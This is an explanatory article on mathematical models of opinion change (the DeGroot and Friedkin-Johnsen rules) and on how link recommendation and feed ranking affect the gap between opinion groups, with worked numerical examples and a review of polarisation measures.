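# Link recommendation and the gap between opinion groups: what opinion models predict and what platform data show

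## The filter-bubble hypothesis and the two basic models of opinion change

Link recommendation is the feature of a social network that suggests new people to befriend or follow. Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and similar services offer it, and they also rank each user's feed, choosing which posts the user sees first. Both features affect whose opinions a person comes across, and many people suspect that they drive groups with different opinions further apart. Some researchers study this possibility with mathematical models in which people in a network influence one another and a platform alters the network. Others analyze platform data or run experiments on users. The two basic models of opinion change date from 1974 and 1990, well before the platforms existed.

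### Pariser's hypothesis

The best-known name for this suspicion comes from *The Filter Bubble*, a May 2011 book by Eli Pariser, an American activist who was then board president of the campaign group MoveOn.org. His concern began with web search. According to the book's publisher, Penguin Random House, Google began to customise search results for each user in December 2009 instead of giving everyone the most broadly popular ones. Pariser learned of this from a company blog post and tried a search alongside a friend. In an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he recalled that their results were almost entirely different. He defined the filter bubble there as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which automatic filters put together from whatever a user is most likely to click on. He objected that what people click on is not the same as what they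 need to know, and that users cannot see the sorting.

In the filter-bubble hypothesis, personalisation first narrows the range of views people see, and this narrower exposure then moves their opinions further apart. A platform that profits from engagement shows people what they will probably click on. People click more readily on what they already agree with, so opposing views drop out of their feeds. Pariser's own summaries mostly stop at this first step. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) emphasises the second and treats the hypothesis as an explanation of growing polarisation. Either step can fail without the other. A recommender might personalise and still show someone more varied news than that person would have looked for, and a one-sided feed might leave its reader's opinions unchanged.

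Much of the literature blurs echo chambers, filter bubbles and self-selection. An echo chamber is a cluster of like-minded people who mostly hear each other, whatever its cause. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A filter bubble is a one-sided information environment that a platform's personalisation produces. Self-selection occurs when people themselves choose partisan outlets and congenial friends. Diggit Magazine's *Filter Bubble* reports that Pariser drew a similar distinction between partisan channels, whose viewers knew the channel was partisan and watched it together, and filter bubbles, in which each user is alone.

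Facebook's own researchers later tried to measure separately the effects of the feed algorithm, users' choice of friends and users' own clicking. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015) presented the work as running counter to claims about echo chambers and filter bubbles. In an essay republished by Gizmodo, Pariser replied that the bubble effect was real but smaller than he would have guessed. He wrote that the algorithm made users about 6% less likely to see content favoured by the other side, and that their choice of friends mattered a good deal more. For self-described liberals, the algorithm reduced such content by 8% and their own clicking reduced it by 6%. For conservatives the figures were about 5% and 17%, so their own clicking had a larger effect than the algorithm.

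Reviews of the evidence seem to contradict each other. Of the 129 studies that Hartmann and colleagues collected, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 found little or nothing. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, another literature review, finds no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis and reports that algorithmic selection generally leads to slightly more diverse news use. Part of the disagreement is over terms. Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" to cover both Sunstein's idea and Pariser's, and their 76 supporting studies show clusters of users with shared views, which homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, could produce without any algorithm. The count is therefore decent evidence that the clusters exist on platforms but weak evidence about their cause. The Reuters Institute adds that data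 from a single platform cannot show that anyone lives in an echo chamber, since the same person may also get news elsewhere, such as from the BBC.

### What a platform controls

Link recommendation relies on predicting which new ties will soon form in a network. In *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004) tested whether a snapshot of the network could help do this. They applied measures of how near two people are to each other in large networks of scientific co-authors, and found that existing ties alone help predict future ones. A recommender can use any such measure to score the people a user does not yet know and suggest those with the highest scores.

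The simplest score counts common neighbours, the contacts that two people share. Jaccard similarity divides that count by the number of distinct contacts the two have between them, so that people with many contacts don't automatically score highest. The Adamic/Adar measure, which *A Survey of Link Recommendation for Social Networks* (2015) describes, gives less weight to a shared contact who has many contacts. All of these scores produce friend-of-friend recommendations. *Affinity Prediction in Online Social Networks* (2014) explains the reasoning as transitivity: if A is a friend of B and B is a friend of C, then A and C will probably be friends too.

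Other scores use connections more than two steps long. The Katz index, one of the methods that *Understanding the network formation pattern for better link prediction* (2021) compares, adds up all the paths between two people and gives longer ones less weight. Rooted PageRank uses a random walk that starts at the user, moves from contact to contact and occasionally jumps back to the start. The people it lands on most often score highest. Large platforms tend to use machine learning to produce the score. According to Network Science Notes' *Link prediction*, Facebook's friend suggestions usually come from an algorithm trained to predict ties from information such as people's attributes and shared friends.

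Scores that use only the pattern of ties reflect opinions indirectly, because where similar people are already connected, a friend's friend is more likely than a stranger to hold similar opinions. A learned predictor can also pick up opinions from attributes that correlate with them.

Feed ranking changes how much a user sees of each contact without changing the list of contacts. Chitra and Musco note that social media have replaced chronological feeds with feeds sorted by likely engagement. Two people can therefore stay connected for years while the ranking shows them almost none of each other's posts.

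### The network in numbers

In the models, a tie between person i and person j has a weight w_ij, which measures how much they influence each other; a weight of zero means no tie. An opinion is a number, commonly between −1 and 1, where the endpoints represent opposite extremes on one issue. This is crude, but similar to what pollsters use. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compare it to survey scales such as the 0-to-10 scale in the European Social Survey. They add that the traditional models have largely left out opinions in the everyday sense, such as those in a column or blog post.

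The graph Laplacian, written L, is a matrix that records all the ties. Each diagonal entry is one person's total tie weight, and each off-diagonal entry is the weight of the tie between two people, with a minus sign. Suppose Ben has a tie of weight 1 with each of Ana and Cal, who have no tie with each other. The rows of L are then (1, −1, 0) for Ana, (−1, 2, −1) for Ben and (0, −1, 1) for Cal. Multiplying L by a list of opinions z gives, for each person i, the sum Σ w_ij(z_i − z_j), which adds up the signed differences between that person's opinion and their contacts' opinions, weighted by tie weight. If everybody agrees, all these sums are zero.

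### DeGroot's rule

Morris DeGroot, a statistician, proposed his rule in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates. As Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, recount, the psychologist John French had already used a version with equal weights in the 1950s to measure people's power within a group. In every round, each person takes a weighted average of the current opinions, usually including their own:

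x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t), where each person's weights W_ij add up to 1.

Such averaging usually ends in consensus. The standard theorem, which Wolitzky (2022) sets out for students in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, requires that a chain of influence lead from everyone to everyone and that the network be aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops share no common divisor above 1. In Wolitzky's example of a network that is not aperiodic, one person listens only to two others, who simply copy that person. If their opinions start at 1, 0 and 0, they become 0, 1 and 1 in the next round, then return to 1, 0 and 0, and alternate forever. If the network meets the first condition, one person giving some weight to their own opinion is enough to prevent this alternation.

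Proskurnikov and Tempo give the exact condition, which is a little weaker. There must be only one closed circle, meaning a set of people who are all linked by chains of influence and listen to nobody outside the set, and that circle must be aperiodic. Two such circles can disagree permanently, and so can two stubborn individuals. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) cites Berger's equivalent test, which amounts to checking whether at least one person's starting opinion has reached everyone after some number of rounds.

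The condition depends on which ties exist, not on how strong they are, which is awkward for a study of platforms. If a feed cut the weight of every cross-group tie (a tie that joins two opinion groups) by 99%, consensus would take longer and settle at a different point, but everyone would still agree in the end. Real societies do not reach this kind of consensus. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Abelson raised the problem of how disagreement can last if influence works by averaging, which Proskurnikov and Tempo list as his "diversity puzzle".

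### The Friedkin-Johnsen rule

One answer is that whatever first shaped people's opinions keeps influencing them. In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) let background conditions set everyone's initial opinion and continue to influence it in every later round, alongside the influence of other people. DeGroot's rule is the limiting case in which this continuing influence of the background shrinks to zero. Friedkin and Johnsen also wanted to settle a dispute between sociologists who studied conformity and those who studied conflict. They claimed that one mechanism produces both outcomes, depending on the pattern of influence.

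The version in common use today splits each person's view in two. The innate opinion s_i is the fixed opinion a person would hold without social influence, and the expressed opinion z_i is the one the person voices after hearing others. In each round every person moves to

z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j) / (1 + Σ_j w_ij).

A person's innate opinion has weight 1, and each contact's opinion has the weight of the tie, so every tie the person adds reduces the relative weight of their innate opinion. The 1990 paper instead gave the background the same weight for everybody. The difference matters when recommending new ties.

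Opinions settle when the rule returns the same numbers that went into it. Multiplying out the fraction and collecting terms gives z_i + Σ w_ij(z_i − z_j) = s_i. The sum is the Laplacian's entry for person i, so for everyone at once (I + L)z = s, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hence

z = (I + L)⁻¹s.

With mutual ties this inverse always exists, so every network has exactly one resting point, and no condition on loops is necessary.

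### Three people under both rules

Suppose Ana and Ben start at 1 and Cal at −1, and that these are also their innate opinions. An opinion group is a set of people whose innate opinions lie on the same side of the issue, so Ana and Ben form one group and Cal forms the other. In this example, each person applies DeGroot's rule by giving equal weight to their own current opinion and to each contact's.

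| Round | DeGroot: Ana, Ben, Cal | Friedkin-Johnsen: Ana, Ben, Cal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.44, 0.17 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.31 | 0.83, 0.44, −0.17 |
| In the end | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.75, 0.50, −0.25 |

The two rules give the same results in round 1, because everyone's current opinion still equals their innate one, but they differ in round 2. Under DeGroot's rule, Cal averages his current opinion of 0 with Ben's 0.33 and gets 0.17. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, he averages his innate opinion of −1 with Ben's 0.33 and moves back to −0.33.

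Proskurnikov and Tempo work out the long-run weights for this same network under DeGroot's rule: 2/7 for each outer person and 3/7 for the one in the middle. The consensus is therefore 2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = 3/7, or about 0.43. Putting the Friedkin-Johnsen result back into its rule confirms it, since Ana gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, Ben gets (1 + 0.75 − 0.25)/3 = 0.5, and Cal gets (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25. The first row of (I + L)⁻¹ is (5/8, 2/8, 1/8), so Ana's expressed opinion is 5/8 her own innate opinion, 2/8 Ben's and 1/8 Cal's, even though she and Cal never speak.

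The group gap is the difference between the two groups' average expressed opinions. Without any influence it would be 2. It falls to zero under DeGroot's rule, but under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule it settles at 0.625 − (−0.25) = 0.875, and a platform can widen or narrow this remaining gap.

### Bubbles, recommendations and manipulators in the model

A filter bubble enters the model as a change of weights, a recommendation as a new tie, and a strategic actor as someone who sets opinions or weights for their own ends. Both rules take for granted that hearing someone draws a person towards them. They work out the consequences of the last arrow in Pariser's chain; whether people really respond that way is a matter for experiments. Here is what three small interventions do to Ana, Ben and Cal under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

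| Intervention | Ana | Ben | Cal | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| Feed ranking moves weight 0.5 from the Ben–Cal tie to the Ana–Ben tie | 0.79 | 0.66 | −0.45 | 1.17 |
| Ana and Cal accept a recommendation and form a tie of weight 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Somebody gets Ben to repeat his innate opinion whatever he hears | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

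The feed ranking in the second row widens the gap by a third without deleting any tie or changing the total weight. Under DeGroot's rule, the same change would only move the consensus from 0.43 to 0.57. This difference is the main reason researchers who study filter bubbles prefer the Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

A friend-of-friend recommender would suggest the new tie because Ana and Cal are both friends with Ben. The tie narrows the gap because it happens to join the two groups. No other suggestion is possible in a network this small, but in a large network with strong homophily, many friends of friends would come from the user's own side.

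In both cases the average expressed opinion stays at 1/3, the average of the innate opinions. Chitra and Musco point out that this holds whenever ties are mutual. A platform that only rearranges such ties can push opinions apart or pull them together, but it cannot shift the average opinion towards one side.

An actor who changes the people themselves can shift the average opinion. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) imagines a person who knows from surveys that a favoured party trails by 49.9% to 50.1% and wants to reverse the figures. Earlier researchers had let such an actor fix the expressed opinions of chosen people, or alter innate opinions within a budget. Ristache and colleagues let the actor change how strongly people resist influence, which turns some of them into stooges like those in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Ben is a stooge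 in the last row of the table. Once he stops listening, the average opinion doubles to 0.67 and Cal moves towards Ben's side, from −0.25 to 0. The gap between the groups still widens, because Cal's view no longer reaches Ana through Ben. A platform can also be a strategic actor, like Chitra and Musco's "network administrator", which reweights ties so that users mostly meet views they agree with.

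## How to measure the distance between two opinion groups

The group gap is one of several measures of how a platform affects its users' opinions. Most studies that use the Friedkin-Johnsen rule report polarisation or disagreement instead, and a change to the network can lower one of these measures while raising another.

### Gap, polarisation, disagreement and conflict

The measures below all use the expressed opinions z at equilibrium. The average of these opinions is z̄, and w_ij is again the weight of the tie between persons i and j.

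| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Group gap | average z of one group − average z of the other |
| Polarisation | Σ (z_i − z̄)², over all people |
| Disagreement | Σ w_ij(z_i − z_j)², over all ties |
| Internal conflict | Σ (z_i − s_i)², over all people |
| Conflict | polarisation + disagreement |

Polarisation is the sum of people's squared differences from the mean opinion, so it grows with the population, although it is often called the variance of opinions. Chitra and Musco note that it equals n when half of n people stand at 1 and half at −1. In *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022) prove that it also equals the sum of squared differences between all pairs of people, divided by n. Polarisation therefore counts every pair, whether or not they know each other, whereas disagreement counts only pairs with a tie.

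*Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) proposed adding polarization and disagreement together. *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (Wang and Kleinberg, 2023) calls the sum "conflict". *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (Li and Zhao, 2021) reviews a version that multiplies disagreement by an adjustable factor. Giving both parts equal weight is mostly a mathematical convenience, because the search for the best network is sure to be a convex problem only when that factor is 1. In a convex problem, an algorithm cannot get stuck at a second-best answer.

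Here are the measures for Ana and Ben, whose innate opinions are 1, and Cal, whose innate opinion is −1 (figures are rounded):

| Network | Group gap | Polarisation | Disagreement | Internal conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties at all | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Ben tied to Ana and to Cal | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| Feed ranking shifts half of the Ben–Cal weight to Ana–Ben | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.56 |
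| Ana and Cal add a tie | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

The new tie narrows the gap but raises internal conflict, because Cal now voices an opinion of 0 while his innate opinion is still −1. The feed ranking widens the gap, but a platform that tracked only disagreement would measure little change, because Ben and Cal differ more than before while the tie between them counts for half as much.

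Polarisation and disagreement can also move in opposite directions. In an example by Musco and colleagues, two people hold the opinion 0 and a third holds 1, and a platform can recommend one tie of weight 1. If it connects the two who agree, no opinions change, so disagreement is 0 and polarisation stays at 0.667. If it connects one of them to the third person, polarisation drops to 0.222 and disagreement rises to 0.111. A recommender designed to minimise disagreement would pick the first tie.

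The group gap can widen while polarisation, disagreement and conflict all fall. For example, four people might have innate opinions 1, 0.2, −0.2 and −1, with a tie of weight 0.25 between each person and each member of the other side. Their group gap is 0.60 and their polarisation is 0.64. If the platform then connects the two allies on each side with a tie of weight 1 and cuts each cross-group tie to 0.2, the gap grows to 0.67. Polarisation falls to 0.50 and conflict falls from 1.15 to 0.99, because the allies' opinions are now much closer together.

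This cannot happen if everyone in a group has the same innate opinion, because conflict is then a fixed multiple of the group gap (4/3 for Ana, Ben and Cal) and the two rise and fall together. Results about conflict therefore also apply to the gap in such groups, but they may not if innate opinions within a group differ.

Some authors use "polarisation" for a different quantity, the distance of opinions from neutrality. Biondi and colleagues give an example with three people, one fully open to influence, one half open and one who never changes opinion. Their opinions start at 0, 0.31 and 1 and end at 0.80, 0.61 and 1. The opinions become more extreme overall, with the sum of squared distances from 0, the neutral opinion, nearly doubling from 1.10 to 2.01. They also become more alike, with the sum of squared distances from their mean dropping from 0.52 to 0.08.

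Measures also diverge in the larger simulations of *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which use language models as the users of social networks. The dispersion of opinions sometimes moved in the opposite direction to segregation, meaning how far people deal only with their own side. The group gap corresponds to the distance between group means, rather than exactly to dispersion or segregation. *SimPol* (2026) lists this distance as "group divergence", following an earlier classification of nine senses of polarisation.

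### A formula for two groups

Suppose group 1 has n₁ members with an average innate opinion of a, and group 2 has n₂ members with an average of b. Every member of group 1 has a tie of weight q to every member of group 2. Ties within each group can have any weights.

When opinions have settled, each person satisfies z_i + Σ_j w_ij(z_i − z_j) = s_i. Add up these equations for everyone in group 1. A tie between two members i and j enters the sum twice, once as w_ij(z_i − z_j) and once as w_ij(z_j − z_i), so it cancels. Only the cross-group ties remain, and together they contribute n₁n₂q times the group gap. Dividing by n₁ gives the average expressed opinion of group 1, and the same steps give that of group 2:

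average of group 1 = a − n₂q × gap

average of group 2 = b + n₁q × gap

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves gap = (a − b) − (n₁ + n₂)q × gap, and so

gap = (a − b) / (1 + (n₁ + n₂)q).

The weight of ties within groups does not affect the final distance between them. Two close-knit groups end up exactly as far apart as two groups of strangers if their cross-group ties are the same. This result depends on the modern form of the rule, in which a new tie takes weight from a person's innate opinion without changing the relative weights of existing contacts.

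The formula also assumes that cross-group ties are spread evenly, whereas most cross-group pairs in a real network have no tie. It can still be a good approximation for a large random network. *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (Wang, Xing and Johansson, 2024) studies networks in which each tie forms independently at random. As such a network grows, its final opinions come close to those on the average network, provided that the people who hold on to their initial opinions are well connected to others. For a stochastic block model, which is a random network with one tie probability within groups and another across them, q is the cross-group probability times the weight of a tie.

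If only a few people have all the cross-group ties, the formula understates the gap. These people already express similar opinions, so each tie between them has little effect, and it influences the rest of their groups only indirectly. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cal, the single cross-group tie of weight 1, averaged over the two cross-group pairs, gives q = 0.5 and a predicted gap of 0.80, while the true gap is 0.88. Once Ana and Cal add their tie, every cross-group pair has weight 1 and the formula gives the exact gap, 0.50. For groups that are uniform inside, spreading a given total cross-group weight evenly produces the smallest possible gap.

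If everyone in group 1 has a higher innate opinion than anyone in group 2, the gap cannot exceed a − b, its value without any contact. Every expressed opinion is a weighted average of innate opinions, and with mutual ties the weights on any one person's innate opinion add up to 1 across the population. Group 1's average is therefore highest when its members put all their weight on innate opinions from their own group, and contact with group 2 can only lower it. If the groups' innate opinions overlap, the gap can exceed a − b. Suppose one group has innate opinions of 1 and −0.5 and the other has 0.5 and −1. If the two people at −0.5 and 0.5 form a tie of weight 1, each moves towards the other member of their own group, and the gap grows from 0.50 to 0.83.

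However the groups are defined, polarisation never exceeds the polarisation of the innate opinions, as *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) notes. So in this version of the model, a platform can cancel some of the moderating effect of social influence, but it can't push two groups on opposite sides of an issue further apart than their innate opinions are.

Biondi and colleagues show that polarisation can exceed its innate level in the general Friedkin-Johnsen model, where people differ in how open they are to influence. For example, suppose two leaders have fixed opinions of 1 and −1, and each has one follower who copies the leader's opinion. If the followers' innate opinions are 0.1 and −0.1 respectively, they end up at 1 and −1, and the gap between the two sides' average opinions grows from 1.1 to 2. A study may therefore find no increase beyond the innate level because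 of the opinion-updating rule it chose.

### Unequal groups

Group 1 moves by n₂q × gap and group 2 by n₁q × gap, according to the two equations for the averages. Each group moves in proportion to the size of the other, so the smaller group moves more. The next table sets a = 1, b = −1 and q = 0.05 and keeps the population at 200. Its last two rows also assume that all members of a group share the same innate opinion.

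| | Groups of 100 and 100 | Groups of 20 and 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Average of group 1 | 0.091 | −0.636 |
| Average of group 2 | −0.091 | −0.818 |
| Polarisation | 1.65 | 0.60 |
| Internal conflict | 165 | 60 |

The gap is the same in both populations because it depends only on the total number of people. With equal groups, both sides end up just short of the middle. With groups of 20 and 180, the minority ends up well over on the majority's side of the middle, at −0.636. The difference in group size alone is enough to cause this, even if no recommender hides the minority. A minority member has 180 cross-group ties with a combined weight of 9, against a weight of 1 for their own innate opinion. A majority member's cross-group ties have a combined weight of only 1.

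The gap is therefore an incomplete measure without the two averages. In the first population it separates groups on opposite sides of an issue, while in the second it separates a somewhat milder majority view from a stronger one. Polarisation is lower in the second population, but mainly because a small group adds fewer large deviations to the sum.

*Measuring Political Polarization* (2015), which applied its method to Venezuelan politics on Twitter, combines the distance between the two camps' centres and the balance of their sizes into one index. The index reaches 1 only if half the population is at each extreme. But it groups people by whether their estimated opinions are positive or negative, and here all 200 expressed opinions are negative, so it would put the minority in the same group as everyone else. Defining the groups by innate opinions avoids this problem, but nobody can observe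 innate opinions directly.

Papachristou and Kleinberg (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks*, also measure the difference between groups, which they call disparity, separately from polarisation. They show that in well-connected networks with recognisable groups, disparity can be arbitrarily larger than polarisation, so a low polarisation score doesn't guarantee that the groups' opinions are close.

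### Less conflict, more discomfort

The minority of 20 accounts for 90% of the internal conflict in the second population, since its members voice opinions so far from their own. Internal conflict is tied to polarisation and disagreement by an exact identity. Shift the opinion scale so that the average innate opinion is zero. The settled opinions satisfy s = z + Lz, where L is the graph Laplacian. Multiplying this expression by itself gives

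sᵀs = zᵀz + 2zᵀLz + (Lz)ᵀ(Lz).

Here sᵀs is the sum of the squared innate opinions. The first term on the right is polarisation, zᵀLz is disagreement, and the last term is internal conflict, because Lz = s − z. So, whenever ties are mutual,

polarisation + 2 × disagreement + internal conflict = sᵀs.

Changing the network does not change the right-hand side of the identity, so the total is 2.67 in all four networks of Ana, Ben and Cal. Chitra and Musco had already stated the identity in 2019 and credited it to earlier work.

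Wang and Kleinberg split the total, sᵀs, into conflict (polarisation plus disagreement) and "unhappiness" (disagreement plus internal conflict). Since the two always add up to sᵀs, any change to the network that lowers conflict raises users' total unhappiness by the same amount. When Ana and Cal add their tie, conflict falls from 1.17 to 0.67 and unhappiness rises from 1.50 to 2.00. When the feed ranking weakens the tie between Ben and Cal, conflict rises to 1.56 and unhappiness falls to 1.10. Wang and Kleinberg call this a paradox and leave it unresolved.

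The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends heavily on the word "unhappiness". By this measure, people are happiest with no ties at all, because their discomfort is then zero. The model leaves out anything else that friends provide. Internal conflict also counts every move away from an innate opinion as a strain, although someone persuaded by a good argument may be glad to have changed their mind.

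The exact trade-off also depends on how one counts disagreement. In the formula for personal stress that Musco and colleagues cite from earlier work, both people at the ends of a tie feel the difference between them, so adding up everyone's stress counts each tie twice. On that count, total stress plus polarisation equals sᵀs, so discomfort trades one for one against polarisation rather than conflict. On either count, a platform that brings groups together in this model makes people voice opinions further from their own.

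### If people keep no innate opinion

DeGroot's rule has no innate opinions to hold groups apart, so the gap shrinks to nothing. Take two groups of equal size in which everyone gives a share c of their attention to the other group and 1 − c to their own, spread evenly within each. After one round, group 1's average is (1 − c) times its old average plus c times that of group 2. Group 2's average changes in the same way, and subtracting gives

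new gap = (1 − 2c) × old gap.

At c = 0.05, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about 7 rounds. At c = 0.01, it takes about 34 rounds to halve. A recommender that steers attention towards users' own side changes only how fast the gap closes. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, by contrast, lowering q from 0.05 to 0.01 in the population of 200 would permanently widen the gap from 0.18 to 0.67.

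In *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, Golub and Jackson (2011) prove a general version for large random networks with any number of groups. For two equal groups, their homophily measure h is the difference between the within-group and cross-group tie probabilities, divided by their sum. This equals 1 − 2c, the factor by which the gap shrinks each round. From the worst possible starting point, n people come close to consensus after roughly log(n)/log(1/h) rounds, within a factor of two. For 1,000 people, that is about 66 rounds at c = 0.05 and about 340 at c = 0.01.

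The total number of ties hardly affects how quickly people reach consensus, provided that the network is not too sparse. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (2008), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a woman with nine friends of her own type and one outsider. If she doubles both numbers, a tenth of the influence on her still comes from outside, and she moves towards consensus no faster. The paper also suggests that if social networking software makes people of one's own type easier to find, and users prefer them, users might gain friends overall while a smaller share of those friends comes from other groups. Agreement by averaging would then take longer, although news that spreads along the shortest path would travel faster.

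They ran the averaging process on real friendship networks from more than eighty high schools, and opinions converged more slowly in networks with more homophily, as predicted. This tests the mathematics on realistic networks, but not whether pupils average their opinions. As an example of lasting disagreement, they cite polls on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that it had. By March 2006 the figures were 41% and 7%, so the gap had shrunk from 38 points to 34. Two polls are too few to distinguish slow convergence under DeGroot's rule from a permanent Friedkin-Johnsen gap with some noise.

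Golub and Jackson also consider a version in which everyone gives the same fixed weight to their initial belief, much as in Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 paper. The gap then survives, but ties within groups no longer cancel out. If the initial belief has a weight of 10% and the innate gap is 2, the gap settles at 1.05 when c = 0.05. If everyone roughly doubles their number of in-group friends, c drops to about 0.025 and the gap widens to 1.38. Under the modern rule, the gap would not change. Whether recommending like-minded friends drives groups apart can thus depend on whether a new friend reduces the weight people give to their own initial belief or the weight they give to their other friends, and the two rules make different assumptions about this.

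### Is variance the wrong measure?

Under DeGroot's rule, both polarisation and the gap end at zero. Many researchers took this as a reason to change the model, since most people believe that polarisation is growing. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) proposes changing the measure instead. It argues that variance doesn't capture what people mean by polarisation, which is a division into distinct groups.

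Different measures can disagree about which of two sets of opinions is more divided. Suppose one set has six opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1 (−1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1), and another has three people at 0.5 and three at −0.5. The second set looks more like two camps, but the first has the larger sum of squared distances from the mean, 2.8 against 1.5. Sarle's bimodality coefficient, a standard statistic for detecting two peaks, is higher for the second set, at 1 against 0.58. The group gap, like variance, is larger for the first set. When each set is split at zero, the difference between the two groups' means is 1.2 in the first set and 1.0 in the second.

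The recommended measures stay the same when all opinions shift by a constant, change sign or shrink by the same factor. These measures do not necessarily fall under DeGroot's averaging rule. Averaging shrinks all differences of opinion, but some shrink more slowly than others. In a network with communities, the slowest to shrink is usually a split between communities. Once the other differences have faded, opinions divide along that split, whatever they were at the start.

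To see how often this happens, they gave random starting opinions to the members of 100 college Facebook networks and applied DeGroot's rule. The bimodality coefficient, which starts at about 1/3 for such opinions, rose in all but five networks, and its median limit was 0.917. The share of a person's contacts on the same side of the average as that person rose from about one half to a median of 0.947. With several issues at once, everyone eventually falls into one of two camps that disagree on every issue, a result the paper takes from earlier work by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel.

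The bimodality coefficient ignores scale, so it cannot show how far apart two groups are. Camps at 0.4301 and 0.4299 get the same score as camps at 1 and −1. If a recommender narrowed the gap from 2 to 0.0002 and left two tidy clusters, the coefficient would not change. It is better suited to explaining how people can come to feel surrounded by their own side while opinions converge. The paper cites studies in which perceptions of polarisation follow group structure more closely than the size of differences, and notes that there is less evidence of people's beliefs actually moving apart.

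The coefficient is also unreliable for groups of unequal size. It equals 1 for any population with exactly two opinions, whether the split is 100 to 100 or 20 to 180. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) tested it on artificial data and found that it often indicates two peaks when a lopsided distribution has only one. Real opinions are often lopsided. On vaccination, for example, one side greatly outnumbers the other.

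## Theorems on a platform that changes whom users hear

Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the gap between two groups depends on the weight of the ties between them, so a platform that controls those weights can widen the gap. Chitra and Musco model a platform whose only aim is to show people less content they disagree with.

### The network administrator

The platform in the model is a "network administrator", which stands for something like a news-feed algorithm. In their talk slides, Chitra and Musco interpret the weight of a tie as how often one person sees another in the feed. Each round has two steps:

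1. Users influence one another until their opinions settle.
2. The administrator treats these opinions as fixed and picks the tie weights that give the least disagreement.

Opinions then settle again on the new network, and the steps repeat. Low disagreement is a proxy for engagement here, although a profit-seeking platform might earn more when users quarrel.

Without limits, the administrator would delete every tie, because an empty network has no disagreement. Chitra and Musco therefore keep each user's total tie weight constant, so that nobody spends less time on the platform. They also keep the new weights W close to the original weights W₀:

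‖W − W₀‖ < ε‖W₀‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and ε is the administrator's budget.

Because the budget counts squared changes, one large change to a tie uses more of it than many small changes that add up to the same amount. If all ties start at weight 1, ε = 0.5 lets the administrator delete one tie in eight and create equally strong new ones. The administrator can delete one in four by spreading the freed weight thinly over many pairs, and can move nearly half of the total weight by also taking some weight from every tie instead of deleting any. These limits allow new ties between strangers, so the administrator can act as a link recommender as well as a feed.

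With only Ana, Ben and Cal, the administrator cannot change any tie while keeping everyone's total weight fixed, so suppose Cal has an ally, Dan, who shares his innate opinion of −1. Each person has a tie of weight 1 with their ally and another of weight 1 with one opponent (Ana with Dan, Ben with Cal). The administrator can reduce disagreement only by moving weight from the two cross-group ties to the two ties between allies, and with a budget of ε it can move ε from each cross-group tie.

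| Budget ε | Group gap | Polarisation | Disagreement | Internal conflict | Disagreement + internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget ε of 0.25 or 0.5, the administrator ends up with more disagreement than it started with because it ignores how users will respond. At ε = 0.5, it halves the weight of the cross-group ties, which initially cuts disagreement from 0.89 to 0.44. The two groups' opinions then move further apart, so the remaining cross-group ties join people who differ more, and disagreement rises to 1.00.

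### Why the process settles

The last column of the table shows why the rounds eventually stop changing the network. For any given network, the settled opinions minimise the sum of disagreement and internal conflict. The administrator's step lowers disagreement and does not change internal conflict, because nobody's opinion changes during that step. Neither step can raise the sum, and the sum cannot fall below zero, so it has to level off.

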